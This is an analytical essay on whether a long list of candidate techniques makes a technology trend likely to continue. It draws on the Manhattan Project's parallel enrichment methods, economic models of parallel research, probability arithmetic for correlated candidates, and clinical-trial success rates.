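# Does a long list of candidate techniques show that a technology trend will continue?

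## The argument from many candidates, and what it must show

A technology trend is a measured quantity that has improved at a roughly steady rate, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the price of a battery. Forecasters often argue that a trend will continue because, although the current technique may be nearing its limits, laboratories are trying a dozen others and one of them should work. They have argued this way about computer chips and fusion power, and more recently about AI scaling, which means improving AI models by devoting more computing power, data and money to them.

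A few terms make the argument easier to judge. The incumbent is the technique that carries the trend now. A candidate is a technique, proposed or under test, that might keep the trend going but has not yet done so. The portfolio is all the candidates that anyone is pursuing for one trend at one time, whether or not the people involved work together. The hit rate is the share of candidates that end up working well enough for the stated purpose. In those terms the argument runs:

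1. A quantity has improved at a roughly steady rate for years.
2. The incumbent will soon stop delivering that improvement.
3. The portfolio contains many candidates.
4. Each candidate has some chance of working.
5. So at least one candidate will probably work.
6. So the trend will continue at about its present rate.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a broader version of this argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Kurzweil wrote that a method such as shrinking transistors gives exponential growth until it exhausts its potential, and then a different method takes over and the growth continues. He counted five such methods in computing since the 1890s, with integrated circuits as the fifth, and expected transistor shrinking to end by 2019 without ending the growth of computing. His evidence is a record of past transitions from one method to the next, rather than a long list of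 present candidates, though forecasters tend to use both at once.

Step 5 needs a calculation, because "many" and "some chance" do not establish "probably" without numbers. The inference from step 5 to step 6 is weaker, because the trend can stop even if a candidate works.

### What "one of them will work" can mean

At its weakest, the sentence means that some candidate will eventually work, at some cost. That is fairly safe to assume when the list is long and its backers are patient, but it is of little use to a forecaster. The sentence can also mean that a candidate will work in time, that is, before the incumbent stalls or an outside deadline passes. Step 6 depends on the still stronger claim that a candidate will work in time and improve things enough to maintain the trend's rate.

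The required gain is how much improvement a candidate must deliver, and by when, for the trend to hold its rate. For example, a quantity that doubles every two years must grow 32-fold in a decade. A candidate that gives one doubling and then stalls extends the trend by two years. A candidate that arrives four years after the incumbent has stalled must immediately give a fourfold improvement to return to the trend line. Forecasters usually have evidence that some candidate will work at all, but their conclusion depends on candidates delivering the required gain.

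### The best case: material for the atomic bomb

The argument looks strongest in the American wartime effort to make bomb material. A bomb needed kilograms of either uranium-235, which makes up less than one percent of natural uranium, or plutonium, which physicists could make in quantity only in a nuclear reactor. In May 1942 nobody had produced enough of either. James Conant, the chemist overseeing the research, wrote that month to Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime science, that five methods were about equally likely to succeed. The centrifuge, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation would extract uranium-235. The other two methods would make plutonium in reactors, one built with graphite and one with heavy water. According to the official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, taking all five to production meant committing $500 million. Conant warned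 Bush that dropping any one might cause a serious delay.

Nobody could have picked the winning method in advance. The economist F. M. Scherer (2011) notes in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* that the methods changed rank several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge looked best. By March 1942 electromagnetic separation had moved ahead, and Bush told President Roosevelt that it might be a short cut. The centrifuge by then looked likely to need tens of thousands of machines, and gaseous diffusion still lacked a barrier that could resist corrosion, as the Department of Energy's *More Uranium Research* recounts. The committee in charge considered relying on the electromagnetic method alone until Conant talked its members out of it, according to *The Manhattan Project*, another official history.

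In mid-November the programme's leaders cancelled the centrifuge and ranked gaseous diffusion below both the electromagnetic plant and the first pile. A month later a panel of industrial engineers nearly reversed that ranking. Their findings appear in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (15 December 1942), held by the National Security Archive. The engineers gave gaseous diffusion the best overall chance and thought the pile might be quickest. They saw no practical solution in the electromagnetic method, which at its current capacity needed at least 22,000 cells to make a kilogram a day.

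The method the engineers favoured nearly failed. In the summer of 1944, when the project was spending $100 million a month, the gaseous diffusion plant still had no usable barrier, the electromagnetic plant had constant operating problems, and the first production pile was unfinished, according to the Department of Energy's *Oak Ridge and Hanford Come Through*. Help came from thermal diffusion, which was not among Conant's five methods. Bush and Conant had considered it in 1942 and judged it too slow. In 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, gave a contractor ninety days to start up a thermal diffusion plant with 2,142 columns, compared with 100 in the navy's version, according to the department's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion*.

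By 1945 engineers were running the three uranium processes in series. According to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*, thermal diffusion raised the share of uranium-235 to about 0.9 percent, gaseous diffusion raised it to as much as 23 percent, and electromagnetic separation raised it to as much as 90 percent. That uranium went into the Hiroshima bomb, and plutonium from the graphite piles went into the Nagasaki bomb.

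According to Scherer, the government initially supported five approaches and sustained four into production. Scherer does not name the four, and the count slightly overstates the success of the original list. Four methods did make bomb material, but one of them was thermal diffusion, which was not among Conant's five, so only three of those five made bomb material. The figure of five is also debatable. The Department of Energy's *Difficult Choices* counts four methods for the same spring because it treats the piles as one. That has some justification, since both piles needed a controlled chain reaction, which nobody achieved until December 1942.

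In this case, "one of them will work" is indisputably true if it means only that some technique would work at all. Even the losing technique eventually did. Engineers couldn't get the centrifuge to work in 1942, but Scherer points out that it later became the preferred method of low-income countries. That later success was no use to the people who had put it on the list.

The bomb programme did less well on timing. Hershberg reports in *Conant & the Bomb* that in May 1942 the programme chiefs predicted that six bombs might be ready by July 1944. Conant thought at the time that a three-month delay could be fatal. In Groueff's *Interview with Dr. James Conant* (1965), Conant said that the July 1944 date "was wrong by a year". The bombs came before the war with Japan ended but after the surrender of Germany, whose progress had been the reason for the hurry.

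The bomb project had no existing trend to continue. The closest thing to a required gain was the amount of material needed per month, which changed as the estimate for one bomb rose from 5–10 kilograms in June 1942 to 15–25 kilograms by December. Electromagnetic separation already worked in the laboratory, but the December panel still wanted about five times the output per cell before it would reconsider the method for full production.

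The project also had advantages that few portfolios share. It had money and first call on scarce materials, without which, Conant told Groueff, nobody could have built the plants. The physics was also sound. The December report put the chance that uranium-235 would explode at 95 percent or better. Had the physicists been wrong about that, every uranium method would have failed, however many separation plants the project built. The bomb makers were lucky not to have such a shared obstacle, meaning a single cause that would make many or all candidates fail together.

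In June 1942, Bush, Conant and General W. D. Styer applied the argument from many candidates to the enemy. They reasoned that if four separate methods all looked workable to competent scientists, the enemy was certain to succeed too, given "sufficient time", in Smyth's paraphrase. The forecast depended on that condition, and Germany surrendered in May 1945 without a working reactor.

### Why a long list is ambiguous

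Merton Peck and Scherer turned such episodes into a general strategy in a 1962 book on weapons development. Scherer quotes their definition of parallel paths as running two or more approaches to a problem at the same time to ensure that "at least one approach will hit the mark at the earliest possible moment". Parallel paths are thus a way to succeed sooner, and the models built on the idea often start by assuming success.

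In an example by the economist Richard Nelson, which Scherer reworks, the air force wants a new fighter and can test one prototype or two in parallel. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to test. With probability 0.4 a design proves good and needs another $50 million and 20 months; otherwise it needs $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the fighter is expected to cost $90 million and take 58 months. With two, the expected figures fall to $88 million and 50.8 months, because the air force is more likely to have a good design to choose. The air force gets its fighter either way, so the second prototype affects only cost and time. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommended the parallel strategy where the advance sought is large, nobody knows which alternative is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

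That is advice to a sponsor about how many approaches to fund, whereas a forecaster has to estimate the chance of success from the number being funded. This is difficult because, by Scherer's results, sponsors should back more approaches both when the prize is bigger and when each approach is less likely to work. In one of Scherer's calculations, each trial costs $1,000 and has a one percent chance of success, and a success pays $25,000 a year for a little over two decades. If all the trials must run at once, the most profitable programme has 108 of them and still fails about one time in three. A long list may therefore reflect a large prize or poor odds, and often both.

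Scherer's historical examples are searches that people remember because they ended well, so they don't settle the matter. Edison is said to have tested 1,600 filament materials, and DuPont made 81 polyamides on the way to nylon.

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) ask how anyone could tell that artificial general intelligence, AI at least as capable as people in every cognitive domain, had come within reach of a crash programme. They borrow the idea of a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily researchers can divide it up and work on the parts simultaneously. They argue that no amount of money would have produced an atomic bomb within three years in 1932, because nobody knew what to spend it on, whereas by 1942 the sub-problems were clear. They count having several approaches to a likely bottleneck as one sign of a large surface area, because progress can then continue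 if any one of them fails.

The reasoning supports the claim that more money would speed up progress, which is weaker than the claim that the goal will be reached by a given date. Levin and Maas also move from alternative approaches to separate sub-problems without distinguishing them. Gaseous diffusion and the pile were alternatives, and either might have been enough. Enrichment, metallurgy and explosive lenses, which they list as sub-problems, must all be solved to build a bomb that uses lenses, so each one adds a way to fail. Forecasters who count "promising lines of research" often count both kinds together. Levin and Maas also mention a false alarm, the US defence research agency's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on a goal that was far from ready for that level of funding.

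Chekhov's *The Cherry Orchard* contains a well-known statement of the opposite intuition. In the first act, the landowner Gaev, whose family estate will be auctioned in August to pay its debts, says that when people suggest a great many remedies for a disease, "it means that the disease is incurable". He says the same of his own plans to save the estate: "I have many schemes, a great many, and that really means none." Later that night he proposes that the family try a bank loan, a rich merchant and a great-aunt, and he swears that the estate will not be sold, but the merchant eventually buys it. All of Gaev's schemes needed somebody else to provide money, and the great-aunt could be expected to send only ten or fifteen thousand roubles, when the merchant had asked whether she would send one or two hundred thousand.

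Doctors stop proposing remedies once they have a cure, so a long list of remedies tends to survive where none has worked. This makes the line from the comedy plausible, though the line itself is not evidence.

If a long list is good news, problems with many candidates should get solved more often, and sooner, than similar problems with few. Candidates should fail for unrelated reasons, and the list should get shorter because some of them go into use. If Gaev is right, hit rates should be low where lists are long, and candidates should keep failing for the same reason, with new ones replacing them but none getting into use. The bomb fits the hopeful view, although even there the leaders had hoped to cut four methods to one or two within six months and got down only to three. The length of a list may also mostly reflect how valuable a solution would be and how much money is available, in which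 case it is weak evidence until someone knows the hit rate.

Someone judging the argument in a particular case has to ask:

1. How likely is it that at least one candidate works, given their number, their chances and how far they depend on one another?
2. What hit rate have similar candidates had from the same stage of development?
3. Is there a shared obstacle that could sink most of the list together?
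4. By what date must a candidate work, and how have earlier promised dates held up?
5. Which technique is carrying the trend, and is the incumbent really finished?
6. If it is, can any candidate deliver the required gain when the incumbent stops?
7. Is the forecaster measuring the right trend, or could the candidates keep one quantity improving while the one people care about stalls?
8. Does the list predict anything that a simple extrapolation, or some other indicator, would miss?
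9. How have past claims that AI scaling would continue fared on these questions, and what odds do the answers give it now?

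## Turning a list of candidates into a probability

Suppose a forecaster has N candidates and gives each the same chance p of working. Each one then fails with probability 1 − p. If the candidates succeed or fail independently of one another, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of twenty candidates has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that they all fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 0.12, so the chance of at least one success is about 0.88. People who say that one of a couple of dozen techniques should work usually have something like this in mind, even if they haven't done the calculation.

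The p in the formula has to be the chance that a candidate does what the forecast requires on time, which is lower than the chance that it works at all. The result also depends heavily on p. With twenty candidates, a p of 5 percent gives 0.64 and a p of 2 percent gives 0.33. A forecaster who can't tell whether p is 2 percent or 10 percent knows only that the probability is between 0.33 and 0.88. Measured hit rates, such as those for new drugs, can narrow that range.

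For a given average chance of success, at least one candidate is more likely to succeed when some are much stronger than others. If four of the twenty have a 42 percent chance and the other sixteen have 2 percent, the average is still 10 percent, but the chance of at least one success rises to 0.92. Dependence between candidates changes this probability far more, usually by lowering it.

### Candidates that fail together

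Computer search allows an unusually clean test of the formula, because a programmer can run the same search many times at once. *The Montparnasse Algorithm for RNA Design* (Cazenave, 2026) describes a program that looks for a sequence of the four RNA building blocks that will fold into a given shape. The simplest way to use a hundred processors is to run a hundred separate searches and stop when one succeeds. If a single search has a 0.2 chance of finding a sequence in a day, the formula gives a 0.89 chance that at least one of ten searches will.

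Cazenave found that this described easy puzzles well and hard ones badly. On the hard puzzles, the separate searches kept reaching the same partly correct designs and getting stuck on the same faults, so extra searches mostly repeated work. On one hard puzzle, independent searches took five hours to get within three base pairs of the target. When Cazenave linked the searches so that they continued from different designs among the best found so far, they got equally close in 28 minutes.

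The simplest way to include this in the calculation is to assume a shared obstacle. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of an obstacle that blocks all twenty candidates, and that without it each candidate independently has a 10 percent chance of success. The chance of at least one success is then 0.5 × 0.88, or 0.44. A hundred candidates would raise this to almost exactly 0.5, and no list could raise it further. In general, if the obstacle exists with probability s, the chance of at least one success cannot exceed 1 − s. A forecaster who already has twenty candidates will usually learn more by studying the obstacle than by finding another candidate.

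If a forecaster's 10 percent already allowed for the obstacle, each candidate must have a 20 percent chance when the obstacle is absent. The overall probability then rises only to 0.49, because it still can't exceed the probability that the obstacle is absent.

A milder kind of dependence arises when nothing blocks the whole list but the forecaster is unsure of the hit rate that the candidates share. The Beta distributions are a standard way to describe uncertainty about a quantity between 0 and 1. Each has two parameters, a and b, and an average of a/(a + b). If the hit rate follows a Beta distribution, the chance that all N candidates fail is the product of N fractions:

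b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + N − 1)/(a + b + N − 1)

Beta(1, 9) has an average of 0.1 and puts nearly all its weight on hit rates below 30 percent. It gives twenty candidates a 0.69 chance of at least one success. Beta(0.1, 0.9) has the same average but puts about half its weight on hit rates below one in a thousand and about 8 percent on hit rates above one half. This is roughly the belief of someone who thinks the field is probably stuck but could be about to open up. Under this distribution, the chance of at least one success is 0.31 with twenty candidates and 0.41 with a hundred. Getting back to 0.88 would take about 730 million candidates.

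The expected number of successes is two in both Beta examples, just as it is for twenty independent candidates. In the Beta examples, though, the successes are concentrated in the cases where the hit rate turns out to be high. Many candidates then work, although the forecaster needed only one, and none works when the hit rate turns out to be low.

Dependence between candidates occasionally raises the chance that at least one succeeds. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, point out that in basic research there is sometimes only one right way to solve a problem, and nobody knows in advance which it is. If a list of ten equally likely candidates includes the right one, each has a 10 percent chance and one is certain to succeed, whereas the formula for independent candidates gives a probability of 0.65. This applies only if the forecaster knows the list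 is complete, which people at the edge of a technology rarely do. The bomb programme's planners left thermal diffusion off their list and later needed it.

### The effective number of candidates

It is useful to express all these results in one unit. The effective number of candidates is the number of independent candidates that would give the same chance of success as the actual, partly dependent list. If the list has a chance P of producing at least one success, and the forecaster's figure for a single candidate is p, then

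effective number = log(1 − P) / log(1 − p)

For the twenty candidates at 10 percent:

| Assumption | Chance of at least one success | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.88 | 20 |
| Shared hit rate uncertain, Beta(1, 9) | 0.69 | 11.1 |
| Even chance of an obstacle that blocks all | 0.44 | 5.5 |
| Shared hit rate very uncertain, Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 0.31 | 3.5 |

If there is an even chance that an obstacle blocks every candidate, an infinitely long list is only as likely to contain a success as 6.6 independent candidates. If the candidates instead share a success probability drawn from a Beta(0.1, 0.9) distribution, lengthening the list from twenty to a hundred raises the effective number of independent candidates from 3.5 to 5.

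These assumptions are extreme, to make the mechanism easy to see. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers*, Sakamoto, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) simulated a fund under conditions closer to ordinary ones. The fund had 40 investments, each with a 4 percent chance of becoming a huge success. They assumed that companies in the same sector tend to do well or badly together, and set the average correlation between companies at 0.12, a figure from research on bank loans. The chance of the fund having no huge success was 19.6 percent with independent investments and 32.4 percent with the correlation, about the same as for 28 independent investments. Spreading the money evenly across five sectors lowered the chance of no huge success to 29.2 percent, but it rose to 32.5 percent when the model also linked companies by region and type of founder.

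Their results also imply that the effective number depends on each candidate's chance of success. In their fullest model, 40 investments are equivalent to about 30 independent ones when each has a 2 percent chance, but only about 20 when each has a 16 percent chance. At 16 percent, the independent formula gives a 0.1 percent risk of total failure, while the correlated model gives 3.1 percent. A forecaster should therefore trust the independent formula least when its result is close to certainty.

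Competition between laboratories is a reason to expect the techniques on a real list to be more alike than they need to be. Dasgupta and Maskin modelled two research teams competing for a prize. Society benefits only from the best result, so it gains from one team's success mainly when the other team fails. But a team also gains when both succeed, because it may still win the prize. It therefore has less to gain than society does from choosing a project whose risks differ from its rival's, and Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that competition makes projects too similar. A list of twenty techniques from twenty competing laboratories may contain far fewer than twenty separate ideas.

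Candidates can also depend on each other through a shared research budget. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) studied technologies whose costs fall by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Spreading investment over several such technologies guards against a bad choice but slows the learning in each. The same could well be true of candidates that share a budget. Suppose that dividing a fixed budget among five times as many candidates cuts each one's chance of success from 10 percent to 2 percent. The probability that at least one succeeds is then 0.87 for a hundred candidates, slightly less than for twenty candidates at 10 percent. If candidates also need some minimum effort to have any chance, the longer list is much worse.

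### How large the success has to be

Even if the 0.88 is reliable, it is only the chance of at least one success. If the trend doubles every two years and each successful candidate provides one doubling, continuing the trend for a decade takes five successes. If each step has a new list of twenty independent candidates, the chance of all five successes is 0.88 to the fifth power, or about 0.52. If a single list of twenty must provide all five, the chance falls to about 0.04.

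The calculation so far has treated success as a matter of yes or no, but candidates deliver gains of different sizes, and the trend usually follows the best of them. Suppose the gains follow an exponential distribution. Small gains are then common and large ones rare, and however large a gain already is, the chance of its exceeding that size by a further fixed amount is the same. The expected best of N candidates is

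mean gain × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

as *Formalization of the generalized Pareto principle and structural typicality of the 20/80-rule* (2026) sets out. To see why, put the candidates in order from worst to best. The expected gap between the runner-up and the winner is one full mean, the gap below that is half a mean, the next is a third, and so on down the list. A longer list only adds ever smaller gaps at the bottom. Ten candidates have an expected best of 2.9 means, twenty have 3.6 and a hundred have 5.2. Multiplying the list by ten doesn't even double the best result.

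Once the forecaster knows the required gain, the same distribution gives p, because a single candidate achieves a gain of at least g times the mean with probability e^(−g). If the trend needs a gain of three times the mean, p is 5 percent, and twenty independent candidates have a 64 percent chance of producing one. If it needs five times the mean, p is 0.7 percent, and the chance falls to 13 percent with twenty candidates and is only 49 percent with a hundred.

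How much a longer list helps depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly the probability falls off for very large gains. *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025) gives the limiting cases for the expected best gain among N candidates. If gains have an upper bound, the expected best approaches that bound. It grows as the square root of the logarithm of N with a bell curve's tail, as the logarithm of N with an exponential tail, and as a power of N with a Pareto tail, where very large gains are much more common. For example, suppose the distributions have the same mean and the list grows from ten candidates to a hundred. The expected best rises from 1.8 to 2.0 times the mean if every gain between zero and twice the mean is equally likely, from 2.9 to 5.2 times with exponential gains, and from 2.8 to 8.9 times with a fairly fat Pareto tail (exponent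 2).

Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, separates how often a new try sets a record from how much it improves on the old one. After K independent tries, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/K, whatever the distribution. The tail of the distribution affects only the size of the improvement. A hundred-and-first candidate therefore has about a 1 percent chance of beating the first hundred.

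This matters for a trend that grows by a steady percentage, because each step must be larger in absolute terms than the last. Jones explains that if the number of tries grows exponentially, the best result also grows exponentially when the tail is Pareto. With an exponential tail, the best result grows only linearly, and its percentage growth falls towards zero. Doubling the expected best of 100 candidates would take about 18,000 candidates if gains are exponentially distributed, but only 400 with the Pareto tail. Jones treats new ideas as combinations of existing ingredients, so that each added ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes. Thin tails are then enough for steady growth, provided that researchers can evaluate the rapidly growing number of combinations. George Akerlof is said to have objected that most of the combinations would be useless.

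Fat tails do occur in practice. de Treville, Petty and Wager (2014), in *Economies of Extremes*, studied a venture-capital firm that evaluated about 700 proposals, invested in 35 and turned away another 66 that looked interesting, for lack of time. They estimated from the returns on stock-market flotations that the value of the best proposals is proportional to the number of proposals raised to the power 0.4. Evaluating 9 percent more proposals would raise the portfolio's value by about 3.5 percent, or $5 million for an average fund. By the same rule, ten times as many proposals would make the best about 2.5 times as valuable.

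With a fat tail, however, the number of candidates is a weaker guide to any one case. Scherer generated 40 sets of 100 project payoffs from a highly skewed distribution, with an average payoff of about $7,000. The best payoff in a set ranged from $58,010 to $1,065,124, a roughly eighteenfold difference between portfolios of the same length drawn from the same distribution. A forecaster who relies on a fat tail can reasonably hope for a very large gain from a long list, but has less reason to expect one by a particular date.

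### What the length of the list is evidence of

Sponsors decide how many candidates to pay for, guided by the same arithmetic, whereas the calculations above treat the list as random. In Nelson's fighter example, a second $10 million prototype raises the chance of having a good design from 0.4 to 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, which saves $12 million in expected later costs. A third saves only $7.2 million, less than it costs, but brings the fighter forward by another 4.3 months. Nelson valued a month's delay at $1 million, which makes three prototypes the best choice. Scherer added the option of testing up to three prototypes one at a time and stopping at a good one. At $80.4 million, this costs less than any of the parallel plans, but it takes 65.7 months. The number of candidates the air force has under test at any moment therefore depends on how soon it wants the fighter.

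A rushed programme can have a longer list of current candidates than a slower one but a lower chance of success. Scherer's programme of 108 simultaneous trials, each with a 1 percent chance, succeeds with probability 0.66. If the sponsor can instead spread the trials over four years and stop after a success, the best plan allows up to 264 trials, with only 66 in the first year, and succeeds with probability 0.93.

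Scherer's rule that larger prizes and poorer odds both call for more candidates has a simple explanation. A sponsor adds trials as long as the next one is worth its cost, which means as long as

chance that all the others fail × p × value of the prize > cost of a trial

The sponsor stops adding trials when the chance that they all fail has dropped to about cost / (p × prize), where p is each trial's chance of success. In Scherer's example a trial costs $1,000 and the prize is worth about $296,000 today, so at p = 0.01 the sponsor runs 108 trials and succeeds with probability about 0.66. At p = 0.05, the sponsor would run 53 trials and succeed with probability 0.93. The harder problem has the longer list and the lower chance of success. Doubling the prize at p = 0.01 also lengthens the list, to 177 trials, but raises the chance of success to 0.83.

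The rule that harder problems get longer lists also fails when the odds are very poor, because trials stop being worth their cost. With Scherer's figures, the number of trials peaks at a hit rate of about 1 percent and falls at lower rates. For the same cost and prize, a sponsor would run 53 trials at a hit rate of either 5 percent or 0.42 percent, but the chance of success would be 0.93 at the first rate and 0.20 at the second.

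Competition adds candidates that no single sponsor would pay for. In the simple probability model in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, some duplication is worthwhile because it makes success more likely, but so many firms enter the race that duplication becomes excessive. A big enough prize can therefore lengthen a list without adding much to its effective number.

A forecaster can allow for this with Bayes' theorem, which in its simplest form multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be tractable, with a 10 percent chance for each independent candidate, or hard, with a 1 percent chance. Suppose also that one in five tractable problems ever has as many as twenty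 live candidates, because people tend to solve them first, and that half of all hard problems do. The likelihood ratio of a twenty-candidate list is then 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The odds on "tractable" fall from 1 to 0.4, which is a probability of 0.29. The chance that at least one of the twenty works is

0.29 × 0.88 + 0.71 × 0.18 = 0.38

For a problem with five candidates, the likelihood ratio of a short list is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so the probability of "tractable" rises to 0.62 and the chance of at least one success is 0.27. The chance is still higher with the longer list, but only by 0.11. Assuming that both problems were tractable would have given chances of 0.88 for the longer list and 0.41 for the shorter one, a difference of 0.47.

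If the length of a list instead depends only on how much money is available, and money is unrelated to difficulty, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the chance of a success is 0.53 with twenty candidates and 0.23 with five. If seven in ten hard problems attract long lists but only one in ten tractable problems do, the likelihood ratio of a long list is 1/7, and the chance is 0.27 with twenty candidates and 0.32 with five. In that case Gaev is right that a longer list is a worse sign. A forecaster can learn which assumption holds only from the record of comparable problems.

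### Learning from the failures

A list of twenty candidates may have started as a list of forty, of which twenty failed. If the candidates have anything in common, those failures are evidence about the ones that are left, and counting only the remaining candidates ignores that evidence.

If the hit rate has a Beta(a, b) distribution, its average falls from a/(a + b) to a/(a + b + k) after k failures and no successes. A forecaster who starts with Beta(1, 9) should lower the estimate for the next candidate from 10 percent to 9.1 percent after one failure and to 5 percent after ten. A forecaster who starts with Beta(0.1, 0.9) should lower it from 10 percent to 5 percent after one failure and to 0.9 percent after ten.

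Suppose ten of the original twenty candidates have now failed. If the candidates are independent and the hit rate is exactly 10 percent, the failures don't change the other candidates' chances, and the probability that at least one of the remaining ten succeeds is 0.65. Under Beta(1, 9) it is 0.34. With the even chance of a shared obstacle, the ten failures raise the probability of the obstacle from 0.5 to 0.74, and the chance of a success falls to 0.17. Under Beta(0.1, 0.9) it is 0.06. Forecasters whose confidence in the remaining ten is unchanged by the failures are implicitly assuming complete independence.

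How much a failure should count also depends on why it happened. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) models a researcher who can come up with new approaches by spending resources. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and a valid one brings success sooner if the problem is easy than if it is hard. The researcher knows neither which approaches are valid nor how hard the problem is, so a lack of success may mean a bad idea or a hard problem. Work on one approach therefore changes what the researcher should believe about all the others, and as failures mount, the researcher should expect less from a new one. The best policy alternates between trying new approaches and going back to old ones, whereas a researcher who knew the difficulty would never go back. A list built this way grows the longer the problem goes unsolved, and it includes approaches that the researcher has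 already set aside once.

Wu's formulas also imply that further failed effort can lower the probability that a problem is hard. Suppose that half of all approaches are valid, that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that a valid approach takes on average one unit of effort to succeed if the problem is hard and half a unit if it is easy. If five approaches have each had one unit of effort without success, the probability that the problem is hard rises from 0.50 to 0.72. After five units each without success, it falls back to 0.51. By then the researcher can be almost certain that all five approaches were flawed, and effort on a flawed approach gives no information about the problem's difficulty.

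This happens because Wu's researcher already knows what share of approaches are valid. A forecaster who doesn't know that should treat the same five exhaustive failures as evidence that the share is low, as in the Beta calculation, and lower the estimate for the remaining candidates. A failure for a reason peculiar to one candidate, such as a supplier going bankrupt, is hardly evidence about the others.

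## Estimating each candidate's chance: drug pipelines

The best way to estimate p, each candidate's chance, is to find out what happened to similar candidates in the past. That is hard in most fields because failures often go unreported. For example, a laboratory that abandons a battery chemistry doesn't have to tell anyone. Records are better in medicine. Every new drug goes through much the same tests before a regulator will approve it, and a 2007 US law requires companies to register their clinical trials publicly, so failures are harder to hide. The review *Need for NAMs* draws on 25 publications with failure rates going back to 1963.

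In the preclinical stage, researchers test a compound in cells and animals. In Phase I, doctors give it to a small number of people, usually healthy volunteers, mainly to check its safety. In Phase II they give it to patients to see whether it works, and in Phase III they test it on many more patients, often against existing treatments. The company then asks a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for approval. The median trial lasts 1.6 years in Phase I, 2.9 in Phase II and 3.8 in Phase III, and most drugs need more than one trial per phase.

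### Why published success rates differ

Those durations come from *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018), which used trial records for 21,143 compounds from January 2000 to October 2015. Of the company-sponsored programmes that entered Phase I, 13.8 percent ended in approval. A programme here means one drug tested against one disease, so a drug tried against five cancers counts as five programmes.

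The usual method, which multiplies together the success rates of recorded trials in each phase, gives only 6.9 percent on the same data. The gap comes from missing records. Suppose 100 programmes went through Phase II and 50 of them reached Phase III, but the database has no Phase II record for 20 of those 50. The usual method gives 30 successes out of 80 programmes, or 37.5 percent. Wong and colleagues assumed that a drug in Phase III must have passed Phase II, so they would restore the missing 20 and get 50 percent. On the real data, this raised the Phase II rate from 38.2 to 58.3 percent. However, a later trial can reveal a missing success but not a missing failure, so their 13.8 percent may be too high, just as 6.9 percent may be too low.

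The best-known industry series uses the usual method. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) lists its success rates: 10.4 percent in the 2014 edition, 9.6 percent in 2016, 7.9 percent in the *New Clinical Development Success Rates 2011-2020 Report*, which the biotechnology trade association BIO published with two partners, and 6.7 percent for 2014–2023.

Counting drugs instead of drug–disease pairs gives a higher figure, because a drug then succeeds if it wins approval for any disease. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) divides the number of new FDA-approved drugs from 18 large companies by the number of active ingredients they had in trials between 2006 and 2022. The average across companies was 14.3 percent, and pooling them (274 approvals from 2,092 ingredients) gives 13.1 percent.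 The sample probably favours success, because Schuhmacher and colleagues chose companies with consistently successful research, and because large companies buy many of their drugs from biotech firms, whose failures do not count against the buyer.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Phase I to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, missing phases restored | 2000–2015 | Drug–disease pairs | 13.8% |
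| Wong and colleagues, usual method | 2000–2015 | Drug–disease pairs | 6.9% |
| Wong and colleagues, missing phases restored | 2000–2015 | Each drug's lead disease only | 21.6% |
| BIO | 2011–2020 | Drug–disease pairs | 7.9% |
| Chancellor | 2014–2023 | Drug–disease pairs | 6.7% |
| Schuhmacher and colleagues | 2006–2022 | Drugs | 14.3% |

The data company IQVIA calculates a composite success rate from the phases that companies complete in a given year. The rate for 2023 was 10.8 percent, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023*. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that industry-wide success rates in the 2026 edition of IQVIA's report had not changed from the year before.

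If each of twenty independent drugs entering Phase I has a 6.7 percent chance of approval, the chance of at least one approval is 0.75. If each has a 13.8 percent chance, it is 0.95. Someone asking whether a particular disease will get a new treatment needs the rate for drug–disease pairs, because approval for another disease doesn't help those patients. The records also count drugs as failures when companies dropped them because they would not sell, which Chancellor calls a leading cause of discontinuation. The chance that a drug would work if its owner kept developing it is therefore somewhat higher than any of these figures.

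A hit rate also gives every success the same weight. AbbVie had the lowest hit rate in Schuhmacher's sample, 8.1 percent, but its drug Humira won approval for eight adult and four childhood conditions and had earned nearly $200 billion by 2023.

### Differences between diseases and over time

Wong and colleagues found success rates from 3.4 percent for cancer drugs to 33.4 percent for vaccines against infectious diseases. Cancer drugs made up 42 percent of the programmes, and excluding them raises the overall rate from 13.8 to 20.9 percent. Twenty independent candidates would have an even chance of producing at least one approval at the cancer rate, and would almost certainly produce one at the vaccine rate.

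Chancellor's figures range from 4.5 percent for respiratory diseases to 19.1 percent for blood diseases, with cancer at 4.7 percent. The two sources disagree about some fields. Heart and circulatory drugs are well above average in Wong's figures, at 25.5 percent, but slightly below average in Chancellor's, at 6.0 percent. The periods and methods differ, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is a real change. A field's average can also hide much worse records for single diseases, such as stroke and Alzheimer's.

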